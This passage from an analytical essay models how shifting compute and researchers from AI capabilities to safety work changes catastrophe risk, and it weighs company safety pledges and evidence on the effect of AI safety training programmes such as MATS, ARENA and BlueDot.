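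Spillovers, where safety work also advances capabilities, make the right share harder to choose. Gan considers a regulator that must set fixed shares before knowing how safety research works, and tests the choice in 13 cases. In the ten without spillovers, the risk is never more than 0.15 percentage points above what a fully informed regulator could achieve with the same kind of rule. With spillovers, the gap can reach 5.9 points. Development then takes less time and customers lose less than the regulator expected, so it could have required more safety work for the same loss to customers.

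### Assumptions behind these risks

The 18 months and the 75 percent risk are the AI Futures Project's judgements, as is the fall in risk to 40 percent if outside assessors cap each company's risk. Gan treats that fall as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to calculate how productive safety research must be. The division of compute, the tenfold gain in research speed from better models and the square-root rule are also assumptions. The square-root rule is plausible, because the cost-share method used earlier gives an elasticity of 0.56 for experimental compute (0.75 × 0.75), close to Gan's 0.5.

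The results depend much more on the productivity of safety research than on the starting risk. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the early safety plan still removes almost half of it, leaving 14 percent. But in Gan's main comparison, if safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as assumed, slowing capabilities research slightly increases the danger, because people spend longer exposed to each generation of models and learn too little in the extra time to make up for it.

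The model also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts, perhaps because a system still under human control helps to align its successors. If the danger continues, the modeled chance of catastrophe is 99 percent with a fixed safety share of 14.8 percent. The ranking of policies is therefore more useful than the percentages, though the ranking also depends on safety research being reasonably productive.

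### What companies have promised and what they do

Proposals for safety compute are much larger than the one figure a leading company has published. Gan collects several of these proposals, which use shares of different totals.

| Proposal or estimate | Safety's share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | 20% | The compute it had secured by then, spread over four years |
| Yoshua Bengio and other researchers, 2024 | At least a third | AI research and development budgets, including work on ethical use |
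| AI Futures Project's example, 2026 | At least 25% | All of a company's compute, for published safety research |
| Anthropic's estimate for one week of 2026 | About 6% | Research compute |

OpenAI pledged a fifth of the chips it had secured by 2023 to its automated alignment project, but none of the chips it would acquire later. If its compute quadrupled every year, the pledged chips would be only about 1 percent of its total two years later. OpenAI disbanded the project's team with most of the planned four years remaining.

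The AI Futures Project would also reserve at least 70 percent of compute for customers, which leaves at most 5 percent for capabilities research. Safety would then get at least five-sixths of all research compute. By Gan's formula, the 18-month journey would take about 33 months. This 15-month delay is longer than the year or so that the group thinks a rival would need to catch up with a leader that had stopped, so a country would probably risk its lead by adopting the rule alone. Gan lists three alternatives from the group: a temporary pause with all chips serving customers, a requirement to do AI research with models that are nine months old, and a limit of 1 percent on each company's monthly risk of an existential catastrophe.

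Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that slowing capabilities research could give alignment, interpretability and testing an extra year or two. In Gan's model, such a delay protects people far more if the freed chips go to safety researchers than if they go to customers. Anthropic estimates that 6 percent of its research compute goes to safety, which is about 4 percent of all its compute if everything that didn't serve paying customers in early 2026 counts as research. Gan's scenario starts slightly higher, at 5 percent.

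Nobody outside these companies can yet check what share of their compute goes to safety. In September 2026, Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and independent audits. The accord sets no minimum for safety compute and, as Gan notes, no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Anthropic's 6 percent figure is based on best-effort labels, and the company plans its compute as a single pool instead of tracking each workload. Even with better records, a company could meet a minimum share by relabelling as safety any work that makes its models both safer and more useful, such as training them to follow instructions.

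## What follows for hiring and for building the safety field?

Anyone hiring for AI safety should care mostly about how much good safety work a person will add, and very little about whether that person leaves a capabilities job. This doesn't hold for a few leading capabilities researchers, or if extra people hardly speed up safety research.

### The full formula

With every condition included, the change in relative pace when m people move from capabilities to safety is

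$$\Delta \ln R \approx a_s\, q\, \frac{m}{L_s} + a_c\,(v-k)\,\frac{m}{L_c}$$

The first term is the speed-up in safety research and the second is the slowdown in capabilities research. As before, q is the movers' productivity relative to a typical safety researcher, v is the share of their old work that goes undone after they move, and k is the spillover from one safety researcher to capabilities research, measured in average capabilities researchers.

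Suppose 100 people move, and the fields have 1,000 and 20,000 researchers. As an illustration, let a_s be 0.5, a_c 0.3, q 0.7, v 0.3 and k 0.2. Then

$$0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.1 \times 0.005 = 0.035 + 0.00015$$

The relative pace rises by about 3.5 percent, and over 99 percent of the gain comes from faster safety research. The table shows the same calculation with a much lower a_s, and with the middle estimates from earlier sections.

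| Assumptions | Safety term | Capabilities term | Rise in relative pace | k at which the gain vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 3.5% | 0.015% | 3.5% | 24 |
| Same, but a_s = 0.05 | 0.35% | 0.015% | 0.37% | 2.6 |
| a_s = 0.3, a_c = 0.2, q = 1, v = 0.5, k = 0.2 | 3.0% | 0.03% | 3.0% | about 30 |

In the first and last rows, almost no ordinary safety work has a k high enough to cancel the gain. In the middle row, a k of only 2.6 cancels it. Training models to follow instructions could plausibly have a higher k than that, so if a_s is very low, adding people to such work might reduce the relative pace. People who think safety research can't absorb more researchers should therefore be pickier about which safety work they support.

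### Five ways to add a person

The choices are easier to compare in units of one average safety researcher. With the illustrative numbers, a person who moves is worth

$$q + 0.03\,(v\,q_c - k)$$

such researchers, where q_c is how many average capabilities researchers the person was worth. The 0.03 is a_c/a_s multiplied by L_s/L_c. In other words, removing one average capabilities researcher for good does 3 percent as much for the relative pace as adding one average safety researcher.

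| Choice | Assumptions, with k = 0.2 | Worth in average safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Convert a typical capabilities researcher | q = 0.7, v = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Convert a leading one, worth 20 average colleagues | q from 1 to 5, v = 0.85 | 1.5 to 5.5 |
| Train a newcomer | q = 0.7, and a 25 to 100% chance that the person would not have joined otherwise | 0.17 to 0.69 |
| Hire a research manager for eight people | Each becomes 15% more productive; the manager may or may not give up research | 0.2 to 1.2 |
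| Reassign a team, per member | q = 0.6, v = 1, without or with chips | 0.62 to 1.2 |

A typical convert and a newcomer who would not have joined otherwise are worth almost the same. The choice between them depends on q and on how much effort each takes to recruit.

For a leading researcher, the main uncertainty is how much of their ability carries over to safety work. Their departure from capabilities is worth about as much as adding half an average safety researcher, and the rest of the benefit depends on what they do next. If a_s were only 0.05, the departure alone would be worth about five average safety researchers, because each safety researcher would then add so little.

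A research manager who gives up their own research to manage eight people breaks even if each becomes 12.5 percent more productive. The case for managing is much stronger if a lack of supervision is preventing an organisation from hiring. A manager who makes room for four newcomers is worth about 2.8 average researchers, provided nobody else would have supervised them. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd, who runs the MATS fellowship, said that teams of 10 to 30 people want research managers more than any other kind of recruit. Few candidates are good at both research and managing people. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a career guide, describes a policy fellowship that received thousands of applications but found only a few qualified candidates to help run it.

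The most important factor in reassigning a team is whether its compute moves too. With λ at 0.75, safety research has an elasticity of 0.25 to compute. If each member brings as much compute as an average safety researcher uses, the compute adds nearly as much as the person. If each brings five times as much, which is possible at a leading laboratory, each member is worth about 3.2 average safety researchers.

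### What training programmes report

80,000 Hours cites an estimate that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026. That is twice the size of the field in the example, but the field won't triple, because some fellows already work on safety and some take more than one fellowship. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* used LinkedIn to trace 647 participants and alumni of nine programmes, and found that 21.5 percent had done at least one other fellowship. Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* reports that MATS fellowship applications are growing 1.8-fold a year, while deployed research talent is growing only 1.25-fold.

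Most graduates seem to stay in safety. Kidd puts the share at 80 percent for people who finished MATS before 2025. Astra pairs its fellows with senior mentors, and Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* reports a share of over 80 percent for the first group. Clay also arrived at about 80 percent, but quickly and without a formal definition of safety work.

These figures don't show how many graduates would have worked on safety anyway. ARENA, a five-week London course in machine learning skills for safety work, received 571 applications for summer 2026, and 26 people finished. Six of them had full-time safety jobs lined up by the end, but all six had their offers before the course began. Six others were applying for jobs, and two of those applications came about directly through the course.

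The participants did think they had learned faster, estimating on average that the five weeks of material would have taken them 9.6 weeks alone. Many people would never finish it alone. *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* reports that participants in TARA, a course with weekly Saturday sessions, gave themselves on average a 41.8 percent chance of completing ARENA's curriculum independently.

Surveys of people already in the field have the same problem. Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026) describes a 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, where Bergal funds such programmes. Sixty percent of respondents listed a programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding among the four biggest influences on their careers. That suggests the programmes matter, but someone who came to safety through a university group might have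 entered the field another way without it.

80,000 Hours tries to allow for this in its estimate for BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. If a tenth of those roles are due to the courses, a team of seven has added nearly 100 careers. But the tenth is an assumption, and if the share is one in a hundred, the team has added about ten.

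A programme can also help its graduates without making the field larger. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how it had helped them, 32 mentioned greater skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. Greater skill adds to safety research wherever the person works. The other three may mainly help a graduate get a job that would otherwise have gone to a similar applicant.

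Kidd says MATS focuses more on speeding up researchers than on converting people to safety, partly because many of its applicants are already proficient. When MATS was raising money for its 2026 programmes, an extra fellow cost $40,800. If the average fellow starts productive safety research six months sooner, each added year of research costs about $82,000, before salary. If the benefit comes only from the one fellow in five who would never have joined the field otherwise, each additional researcher costs about $204,000.

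Astra is more expensive. According to *Astra Fellowship*, a listing of the programme, each fellow receives $8,400 a month and a research budget of about $15,000 a month for five months, a total of about $117,000. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 cost-effectiveness models of field-building programmes are now mainly of historical interest, because the field, its pay and its need for computing power have changed.

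MATS's job advertisement *Impact Analyst* (2026) calls the organization's understanding of its own impact "still more qualitative than it should be". The new analyst is supposed to find out how much one more fellow or mentor is worth.

### How many graduates work on capabilities?

Few graduates seem to go into capabilities research, though the counts differ. In a 2024 survey of 72 alumni, MATS put the share at 1.4 percent, or one person, but the MATS report describes three alumni who chose that category. Two worked on pretraining at Anthropic, and one of them also worked on alignment. The third was at an incubator for start-ups meant to improve safety. Clay estimates that 4.5 percent of fellows across the nine programmes work at frontier laboratories outside the safety teams, and some of those jobs may not involve research.

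In a later comment on Bergal's essay, MATS gives a less favourable figure of one alumnus in a capabilities role for every eight in safety. MATS also guesses that one new safety researcher makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, though it says ten "isn't crazy". In the illustration above, the number is about 23. Eight safety researchers then make up for about 187 capabilities researchers, so losing one graduate to capabilities reduces the gain by about half a percent. Even with an a_s of 0.05, the reduction is only about 5 percent.

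Averages like these can miss the most damaging cases. One commenter on Bergal's essay argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of efforts to build a community around AI risk, and that if those efforts are to blame for the companies, they have probably done more harm than good. By the formula, a graduate whose company speeds up all capabilities research by 1 percent cancels the work of about 29 new safety researchers.

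Bergal replied that anyone who blames field-building for the companies should also credit it with the wider movement concerned about catastrophic risks. Bergal thinks that without that movement, the world would have faced the same dangers almost as soon and been less prepared for them. Nobody can test that claim, but it is easier to accept Bergal's other point, that today's programmes are unlikely to speed up AI as much as the early community may have done.

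### Recruiting from capabilities laboratories

Some people want the safety field to persuade capabilities researchers one by one, and to make capabilities work as unfashionable as working for an oil company. They argue that fewer than 1,000 people, mostly at a few companies and top universities, really advance general AI, so a campaign could reach all of them. They add that senior converts could supervise newcomers and make it easier to persuade others.

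Critics answer that most researchers stay where they are because of pay, status and interesting work. Several prominent researchers have already spent dozens of hours on the arguments about AI risk without being convinced. An organised campaign of private conversations might seem manipulative to the researchers it targets and harden their opposition. Explaining how powerful AI could become might also encourage reckless people to race to build it.

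For typical researchers the critics have the better case, because a capabilities researcher who converts to safety is worth hardly more than a newcomer. If converting one capabilities researcher takes as much effort as recruiting three equally productive newcomers, recruiters should look for newcomers.

The supporters' case for a smaller campaign depends on how hard it is for employers to replace the people who leave. If only 1,000 people matter to capabilities and 100 of them leave, the capabilities term in the example grows from 0.015 to 0.3 percent, still less than a tenth of the safety term. If their employers also can't replace any of their work, it grows to 2.4 percent. Recruiting from the laboratories therefore makes most sense for the few people with very rare skills, especially if they can also supervise others in safety.

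### Taking a safety job inside a laboratory

Laboratories offer safety researchers computing power, high pay and access to unreleased models, and they are hiring quickly. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year, and that one manager there had 18 direct reports. A manager with that many reports has little time to supervise each one, so a beginner might learn more elsewhere.

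A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* argued that safety staff at the AI labs had achieved almost nothing for alignment. As evidence, they cited the Chinese model Kimi K2, which they considered about as well aligned as Anthropic's models and as likely to be safe if scaled to superintelligence. The commenter also thought that working for a lab had pushed many researchers to understate the risks in public.

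Kidd disagreed that Anthropic's safety work has no value, and wanted more people at both Anthropic and Kimi's developer to work on the safety of the most dangerous future systems. Kidd aims to lower the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making a system safe, so that companies are more willing to pay it.

The comparison with Kimi K2 is weak evidence for the critic. If another company's model behaves equally well, that may be because its developers learned from published safety research, including the laboratories' own. The critic's worry about public honesty is harder to answer, and the formula leaves it out. If an employee who stays quiet would otherwise have helped persuade a government to act, the loss could exceed the value of their research.

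Access can easily justify the job on research grounds alone. If it doubles someone's q from 0.7 to 1.4, the spillover from their work would have to rise by the equivalent of about 23 average capabilities researchers to cancel that gain. The job is a poor choice if the employer controls what they study and can move them to capabilities, or if they could do the same research outside. Someone considering an offer can ask about all of this, and whether they may publish results that embarrass the company.

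### More people or better direction?

Kidd wants the safety field to grow 10- to 100-fold in eight years, which would take growth of 33 to 78 percent a year. At 25 percent a year, Kidd's figure for deployed talent, the field would grow about sixfold. If computing power stayed fixed, even tenfold growth would speed up research only 3.2-fold with an a_s of 0.5, and twofold with an a_s of 0.3.

Kidd argues that many lines of safety research can use more people, and that most talented people still work outside the field. If good ideas are scarce, more people trying different things should produce more of them. Programmes can deal with weak applicants by keeping standards high.

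The critic of *AI safety undervalues founders* replied that people who fall short of the bar stay around, learn what selectors look for and press for lower standards, which makes good candidates harder to recognise. The critic thought the quality of MATS fellows had already fallen and claimed that half of recent fellows could not explain why AI might threaten human existence.

Kidd called that claim incorrect, pointing out that MATS accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3 percent in summer 2025, and that coding scores and mentors' ratings had risen. The critic was not persuaded, because a flood of applicants trying to look suitable would also lower the acceptance rate. Kidd agreed that mentors increasingly choose people more for their ability to carry out research than for their knowledge of AI safety strategy, but considered this an advantage.

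In *Simon Lermen's Shortform*, Lermen compares MATS's fourth and eighth programmes from personal experience. Lermen guesses that quality fell slightly, and remembers more very impressive people in the fourth but also more very incompetent ones. This fits both accounts, since stricter selection may have removed the weakest fellows while also missing some unusual people who would have done well.

Growth can fail to increase total effort if it makes existing researchers less productive. In the example, 100 newcomers with a q of 0.7 add as much effort as 70 average researchers. If supervising them and reading their work makes everyone, newcomers included, 6.5 percent less productive, the gain disappears.

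Better direction can do as much as a lot of hiring without the need to train new people, which matters more if time is short. One commenter on Bergal's essay expected that perhaps half of the people who started working on AI safety in the following year would never catch up with AI systems' research ability. Another replied that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research. When someone else asked whether short timelines favour direct work over field-building, Bergal answered that many people do useful work within a year of getting involved.

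Hiring more people makes sense where experienced researchers can supervise them and the work is easy to divide. Elsewhere, the next hire should probably be someone who improves how projects are chosen, such as a research manager or a grantmaker. Coefficient Giving expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, according to its recruitment appeal *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. At $200,000 a person, that would pay for 150 researchers, so even a small improvement in how one grantmaker chooses projects could be worth several extra recruits.
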